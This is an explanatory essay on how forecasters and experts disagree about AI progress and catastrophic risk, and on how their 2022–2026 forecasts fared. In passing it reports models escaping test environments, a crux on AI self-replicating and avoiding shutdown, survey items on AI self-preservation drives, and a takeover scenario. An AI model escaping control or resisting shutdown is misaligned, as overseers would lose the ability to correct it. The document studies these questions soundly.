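This measure adds the accuracy Nora would gain by adopting Omar's forecast if he is right to the accuracy Omar would gain by adopting hers if she is right. On this scale, the crux closes 44% of their disagreement. A related score, the value of information, measures how much of one person's own uncertainty the answer should remove, which is about 6% for Nora and 11% for Omar.

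### The cruxes they found

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

None of the cruxes came close to settling the argument. The best one for narrowing it was whether METR, or a similar organisation, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can find ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

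For the middle pair it would remove about 5% of the disagreement. One of them started at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%, and the sum used for Nora and Omar takes their expected gap from 22.7 points to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in points.)

Most of that narrowing would come from the case where no evaluator reports such abilities by 2030, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. If an evaluator does report them, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptics gave such a report only a 1% chance. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 don't settle the question by themselves, because an evaluator must conclude that models can do all three things.

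For both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if that happened. The skeptics' top question was whether the typical XPT superforecaster would by then put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group probably expected to be persuaded by whatever had changed its peers' minds, not simply to copy them.

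Learning the answer to the question about safety researchers would, on average, move the groups further apart. The concerned participants thought the researchers would probably not halve their own estimates. If the researchers didn't, the concerned participants would become more worried, while most skeptics would not change their views.

The median person in each group wouldn't change their forecast at all if US growth averaged 4% a year, if AI wrote published review articles and hit apps by itself, or if the US government made companies test AI systems before release, though all three are popular topics of public debate.

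The skeptics' low starting point limits how much they could expect their forecasts to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Better cruxes may also exist. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for some in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions.

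The forecasts behind these scores are also unreliable. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median chance of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if this happened. In the one-hour version it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any such deaths. One participant gave 90% and another 6%. If the same event can raise the forecast after ten minutes' thought and lower it after an hour's, small differences in the ranking of cruxes mean very little.

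### This century and the next thousand years

The two groups came much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 (it is now about 5.4).

| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
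|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each row is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group puts the chance of something terrible happening within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as substantial evidence that the two sides differ less about the long term.

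However, much of the agreement comes from the wider list of outcomes rather than the longer period. The concerned group's starting median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the skeptics', but its median for the wider list by the same date is less than five times theirs. The groups agree about some items, such as people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse this century, which the skeptics put at 4% and the concerned group at 2%. They remain far apart on AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100, which the skeptics put at 0.02% and the concerned group at 12%. A forecast for the year 3023 is also close to a guess, and participants on both sides stressed how little they trusted their long-range numbers.

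Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

Skeptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time, as with self-driving cars, and thought AI would need better robots to gain power over the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI this century without using it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

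### Which outcome needs luck?

Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Both groups distrusted predictions that need many things to happen in a row, but they disagreed about which prediction that was. Skeptics thought it was extinction, because someone would have to build a superhuman system, the system would have to pursue a deadly goal, safeguards would have to fail, and the system would have to reach people everywhere. Concerned participants thought it was survival, which would take a long series of successes because there are few ways for things to go well with a system far more capable than people.

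The estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require several steps. Suppose there are four steps, each with an even chance. If all four have to go wrong for humanity to die out, the chance of extinction is about 6%. If all four have to go right for humanity to survive, it is about 94%. The two groups can therefore reach very different estimates without either making an arithmetic error.

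They also looked to different parts of history. Skeptics pointed out that societies usually change slowly and that people tend to react when a technology becomes dangerous. Concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that disappeared after humans reached their continents. Rosenberg and colleagues found skeptics less willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and more willing to be persuaded by demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. It would be hard to settle this disagreement about what kind of evidence people should trust by resolving a crux about 2030.

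### What faster AI research would lead to

A 2025 pilot study found a similar split between forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of their effects on the world. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would happen if AI began to automate AI research.

The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The organisers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. For example, effective compute grows fourfold if computing power doubles and better algorithms need only half as much of it for the same result. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much within two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

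| Median chance that progress triples in speed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |

This condition closes most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. The experts barely change theirs, perhaps because they already expected such systems or thought other obstacles mattered more. Success on day-long research tasks wouldn't have the same effect, since many in both groups already expected it by 2027.

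The experts and superforecasters no longer agreed when they were asked about society. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained because even several times 0.5% is only a few per cent.

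Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy. Superforecasters were divided about whether it would mean AGI and thought that physical constraints and human intervention would limit the consequences. So even people who agree about how fast AI research will advance can disagree about the danger by a factor of 36 or more.

### What groups this small can show

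None of these studies can show how far apart experts in general are. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% reflects how they recruited. Only four of the 22 people started between 1% and 10%. The median was 5% in both ESPAI and LEAP, though for somewhat different disasters, which suggests that a typical expert would not have fitted well in either group.

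The XPT was larger and didn't require its experts to hold strong views, but participants still had to volunteer. Its organisers posted a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the effective altruism movement's forum. Advertising there is likely to attract people who already think about extinction. In the METR pilot, only five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning. METR warns that these experts don't represent AI experts in general and that some of the pilot's medians are fragile, because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

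People on each side also disagreed with one another, which the medians don't show. In "Roots of Disagreement", six of the eleven concerned participants thought that a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people could control very capable AI. The other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Among the skeptics, five thought it would make catastrophe more likely, two thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not just two.

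Even a study this small can refute the general claim that hearing the other side's arguments is enough to produce agreement. If that were true, 22 informed people with eight weeks, moderators and expert guests should have come closer than they did. It is harder to say whether argument works on anyone else, because the organisers picked people with firm opinions and well-developed reasons for them, who may be the hardest to persuade. Most of ESPAI's respondents had not thought a great deal about such questions, and eight weeks of discussion might change their forecasts considerably more.

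## Whose forecasts have come closest so far?

The forecasters barely changed their minds after weeks of argument, but some of their questions now have answers. Most groups underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. Forecasts about the economy, public opinion and risk have a more mixed record.

### How to score a forecast

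The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. For an event that happened, a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 and a forecast of 9% scores 0.83, so the 9% forecast is better, but both are much worse than answering 50%.

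Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A single event is weak evidence of skill, though. Suppose fifty unrelated events each have a true chance of 2%, and one of them happens. Someone who said 2% every time gets an average score of 0.020, and someone who said 9% every time gets 0.025. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster did better overall, but anyone who looked only at the event that happened would rank the second higher.

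Many AI forecasts give a middle estimate for a date or a quantity instead of a probability. Readers can easily see whether such a forecast was too high or too low, but not how surprised the forecaster should be.

### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) finished their forecasts in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they assigned to what later happened in AI:

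| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. On the olympiad, their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95.

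Even so, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, because many of those questions weren't about AI. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology, for example. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. If superforecasters generally expected slow change, that would explain why their errors were larger than the experts' on AI and smaller on climate.

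Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat the rule that assumed trends would continue.

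### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a project that explains trends in AI, asked people to forecast the coming year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Most of the 421 forecasters found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, which made them far more worried than the researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

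| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
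| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of AI's abilities, but the best one would have been much less accurate if its survey had closed a few weeks earlier. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already too low by the end of 2024. About two-thirds of the people on the final leaderboard (275 of 413) made their forecasts after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

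On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion a year for the three companies at the end of 2024, would still have given only $19 billion.

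The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training to create CBRN threats. Being right about FrontierMath didn't make these people good at forecasting risk, though three questions are few and a company's rating of its own models isn't a measure of harm.

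### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025, so its members knew about ChatGPT and reasoning models, but many of their forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress. Aigazine reports that 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026 AI had scored 94% on it, according to Todd, who belongs to the panel and reviewed AI forecasts in October.

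| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP's median expert, late 2025 | 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025 |
| Most forecasters, according to Todd | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
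| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion |
| ESPAI's median respondent, December 2024 | AI solves a major unsolved maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

LEAP's fourth survey, on AI research and development, asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The error looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out below the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Several earlier models had solved one each,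 three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added just two to those AI systems had already solved. The question counts the best result on any version of the set, so a later, harder version can't lower the answer. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would make the error much larger.

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes dangerously powerful within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that real events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. The scenario was then 16 months old, so the world would be where the scenario was after 11 to 14 months, or two to five months behind. If that pace held, an event the scenario placed three years after publication would happen about 4 to 15 months late.

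That is a strong record for such a bold forecast, although its creators graded it themselves. They presented *AI 2027* as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so the forecast hasn't failed if events run somewhat behind it. The dates for the scenario's most dramatic events haven't arrived yet, and its creators disagree about when AI will reach the next major stage, at which the company that built an AI would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. If companies go as fast as the technology allows, Kokotajlo's median date for that stage is November 2027 and Lifland's is January 2030.

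### Mathematics

The largest miss is on when AI would solve an unsolved problem in mathematics. Todd reports that the median ESPAI respondent in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. The previous edition's combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. So researchers may have pushed the expected date later less than two years before AI solved such a problem, although the two figures may come from different calculations.

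In the 2023 edition of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine showing AI several famous, long-unsolved math problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and telling it to "solve one without more input from humans".

In September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, in 372 papers by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal models.

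The Riemann proof may not count as a solution "without more input from humans", because Alpöge contributed to it. But the question requires only one solution, and it doesn't have to be to a Millennium Prize problem. Even if people had guided the models through all the hundreds of solutions, 2054 would be a good forecast only if removing that guidance took almost three more decades. The forecast looks even worse because the survey asked when a laboratory could do this within a year, and a laboratory that succeeded in September 2026 could presumably have met that condition up to a year earlier.

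A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026. A researcher whose median was 30 years away, and who saw the same chance of success in every year until it came, would put the chance of success within two years at 1 − 2^(−2/30), or about 4.5%. If success did come in that time, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.91. That is a bad score, but the forecast wouldn't be absurd, since events with a 4.5% chance do happen. The actual respondents may have given 2026 a higher or lower chance than this.

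LEAP asked when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one, an easier test that the Riemann proof clearly meets. Its experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so no group on the panel expected it so soon. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

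Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this is only one forecast, and many public figures make predictions about AI. To judge Schmidt's skill, we would need to score his other forecasts too.

Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart.

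Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium Prize problems as a sign that it was time to panic, so it is hard to dismiss this milestone as one that enthusiasts picked afterwards. He also wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical uses yet for OpenAI's results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

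### Forecasts that were too fast, or about right

Company leaders mostly erred in the other direction. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That is a delay of at most a year, but it makes the wait up to three times as long as predicted. At the same ratio, an event predicted for two years ahead could come four years late.

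The leaders' boldest predictions are hard to score. Dario Amodei predicted AI that outdoes almost everyone in 2026 or 2027, so his prediction has another year to come true. Elon Musk's date for AI smarter than any single human has passed, but he didn't say how to test it.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. He had written in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment by about 2030, but nothing like that has happened so far.

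Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected public concern to reach about three times its actual level. Some thought job losses and fear of AI would push it above 5%. The forecasters also overestimated AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train models specifically for it.

Experts haven't always underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 edition of ESPAI with what AI could do about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. AI could write school essays by then, but it still couldn't fold laundry or win at Angry Birds. An analysis on the site of the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power,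 research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. He says superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer.

He was also scoring his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Admitting that his forecasts were too slow supports that larger argument, so it is less of a concession than it sounds. His record is also better than "underestimated" suggests. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three outcomes fell within his range and two came much faster than he expected. LEAP usually asks for ranges that should contain the outcome half the time. If he used those, three out of five is about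 what a good forecaster would get.

Reviewing forecasts before their dates arrive also makes underestimates of progress easier to catch than overestimates. The expert forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 proved too low within weeks. LEAP's forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 might be far too high, but nobody can show that before 2030. Most of the misses in the table of overtaken forecasts are underestimates.

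A fairer test uses only questions whose dates have passed, whatever the outcome. Of the AI Digest survey's seven numerical questions for the end of 2025, forecasters were too low on three, too high on two and almost exactly right on two. Todd adds that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, but the true figure was 5.7%. These results still lean towards "too slow", but much less than his headline does. Early checking can't explain the size of the largest misses, such as a forecast of 2054 for something that happened in 2026.

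The misses may largely share one cause. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. This one mistake would make a forecaster too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and software tasks, so the misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. We can learn little from them about how the same person would do if the trend changed again. Most of the abilities involved are also in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, so the misses are weak evidence about robots or medicine.

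Success on benchmarks carried over to real work in mathematics, where AI came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath and solved famous open problems in the same few months. Elsewhere the connection is weaker. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves enormous programs and many jobs at once. Even the AI Digest's bullish forecasters underestimated revenue, which shows that customers find AI useful. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of US GDP, so AI companies can grow very fast without much visible effect on the economy.

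Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show who is right about when human-level AI will come. In the AI Digest group, members who expected HLMI after 2030, the group's median date, were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner, though the AI Futures Project suggests that, taken naively, the group's accuracy means the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful can expect high scores soon and HLMI decades later.

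The same problem applies to forecasts of catastrophe. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A sharper test will come in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

An error about the speed of AI progress should still affect forecasts of risk. LEAP's answers suggest that if the events of 2026 convinced the panel's median expert that progress to 2030 will be rapid, that expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 should rise from 2% to 5%. FrontierMath results can't establish whether either estimate is close to correct.

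## Do experts divide into camps, and must one choose between hype and danger?

If experts formed camps, we could predict most of an expert's views on jobs, extinction and what governments should do from their view on how fast AI will progress.

If experts divided into camps, survey data would show two patterns. Answers to a single question would cluster around two values, with few in between. Answers to different questions would also be correlated, so that people who expect powerful AI soon would mostly expect huge effects and great danger, and want strict controls. Neither pattern is enough alone. Height and weight are correlated, but most people are near the middle on both, so they don't form two camps. The foreign policy experts in CFR's survey split into two clusters over who will build frontier AI, but largely agreed about how governments would cope.

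A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they rise together perfectly, and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. Suppose we know that someone is in the more worried half on one question, and we guess that they are in the more worried half on another. If the answers to both follow bell curves, we would be right 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.25, 67% with 0.5 and 86% with 0.9. Saying that experts divide into camps suggests a correlation near the top of that range.

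The large surveys don't clearly show experts splitting into camps or choosing between hype and danger. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive form one broad spread, and most ESPAI respondents see some chance of both wonderful and terrible outcomes. But ESPAI has few questions about why people are or aren't worried. Two smaller studies looked more directly at what experts disagree about.

### Two outlooks among 111 experts

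The best evidence for camps comes from Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people. Most were authors at the NeurIPS conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed with six of them and the average rating in each group.

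| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
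| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People who agreed with the fourth statement tended to agree with the fifth, and Field calls this outlook "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

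So answers were correlated, but the ratings don't seem to cluster at opposite ends of the scale. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the standard deviation would be 2. If they had spread evenly over the five options, it would be 1.41. The largest standard deviation for any statement was 1.32. Two milder groups, one answering "disagree" and the other "agree", would give about 1, so the figures are consistent with a mild division but not with a field split between the extremes.

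At least 20% of respondents also mixed the two outlooks, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated. These views are compatible because someone can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it. Industry respondents, not safety researchers, disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time.

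The survey also links skepticism to unfamiliarity with ideas from AI safety. One of these is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. 63% of respondents had at most heard of it. Another is scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

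That may be true of some people, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample (about ten people at most), could have produced it. They knew the concepts best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. If they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and the scale's standard deviation was 1.3 (both numbers are assumed), the difference between them and everyone else would give a correlation of about −0.23, even if knowledge made no difference among the other 91%.

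It is also unclear whether reading about AI's dangers makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Field tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Still, the result is consistent with the failure of much longer discussions to bring worried and doubtful people into agreement.

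### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined whether people disagree about AI itself or about what it will do to the world. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it, though the researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and regions of everyone they had invited.

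Participants made an overall forecast for the US economy, then further forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios like LEAP's. The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance, with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
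| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The economists' growth forecasts varied, and Karger and colleagues wanted to know why. They combined the forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts. To see what the division means, take two invented economists:

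| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3.2% |

Ada expects growth of 2.2%. If she adopted only Ben's view of AI progress, her forecast would fall to 2.1%, but adopting only his view of AI's economic effects would raise it to 3.4%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about AI's economic effects, although Ada thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ben does.

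The real economists were similar:

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth to 2030 | Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement among forecasters accounts for 16.4% of the variance in growth forecasts, and almost all of that disagreement is about AI's economic effects. An earlier analysis by Cunningham concluded instead that forecasters mostly agree about these effects and disagree about how capable AI will become.

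Both conclusions could be right about different people. Disagreement about AI progress contributes

Var(p) × (g₁ − g₀)²

to the total variance, where *p* is an economist's probability of rapid progress, *g*₁ is average expected growth if progress is rapid, and *g*₀ is average expected growth if it isn't. Economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If their probabilities had a standard deviation of ten points, this term would be 0.1² × 1² = 0.01, which is less than half a per cent of the total variance of 2.23. If they expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would contribute a hundred times as much. The 0.3% is therefore tiny partly because these economists share the belief that even very capable AI would change growth modestly. Among people who expect an economic explosion, the arrival of the technology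 could be the main thing to argue about.

The method also inflates the share of disagreement attributed to AI's effects. Participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for rapid progress, so the researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. As a result, someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about effects. This probably matters little for growth, because the median economist's growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation using that difference raises the share attributed to disagreement about AI progress from 0.3% to about 2%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also imagine different abilities when they read "rapid", but they judge from participants' written explanations that this had a limited effect.

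In the table, more than four-fifths of the variance in growth forecasts comes from economists' own uncertainty. That share is even larger than in LEAP, and much larger than confident camps would produce. The forecasts for work in 2050 come closer to a divide, particularly among the AI experts, for whom disagreement about effects made up 62% of the variance. Even so, that figure could reflect a wide spread of views among fairly confident people rather than two groups.

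Economists' views on AI progress were only loosely related to their views on its effects. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median chance tended to forecast slightly more growth and slightly fewer people in work, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with those of the other economists.

Policy views were even less closely tied to forecasts. The public's economic forecasts were close to the economists', yet 57% of the public supported guaranteeing everyone a federally funded job, compared with 14% of economists. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers. People with similar forecasts can want very different policies because they disagree about what government does well.

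### People who fit no camp

On 10 November 2026, two groups that many people would put in opposite camps published statements about where AI is going. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for calling AI a "normal technology". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they counted electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term is less dismissive than it sounds. They rejected treating AI like a separate species.

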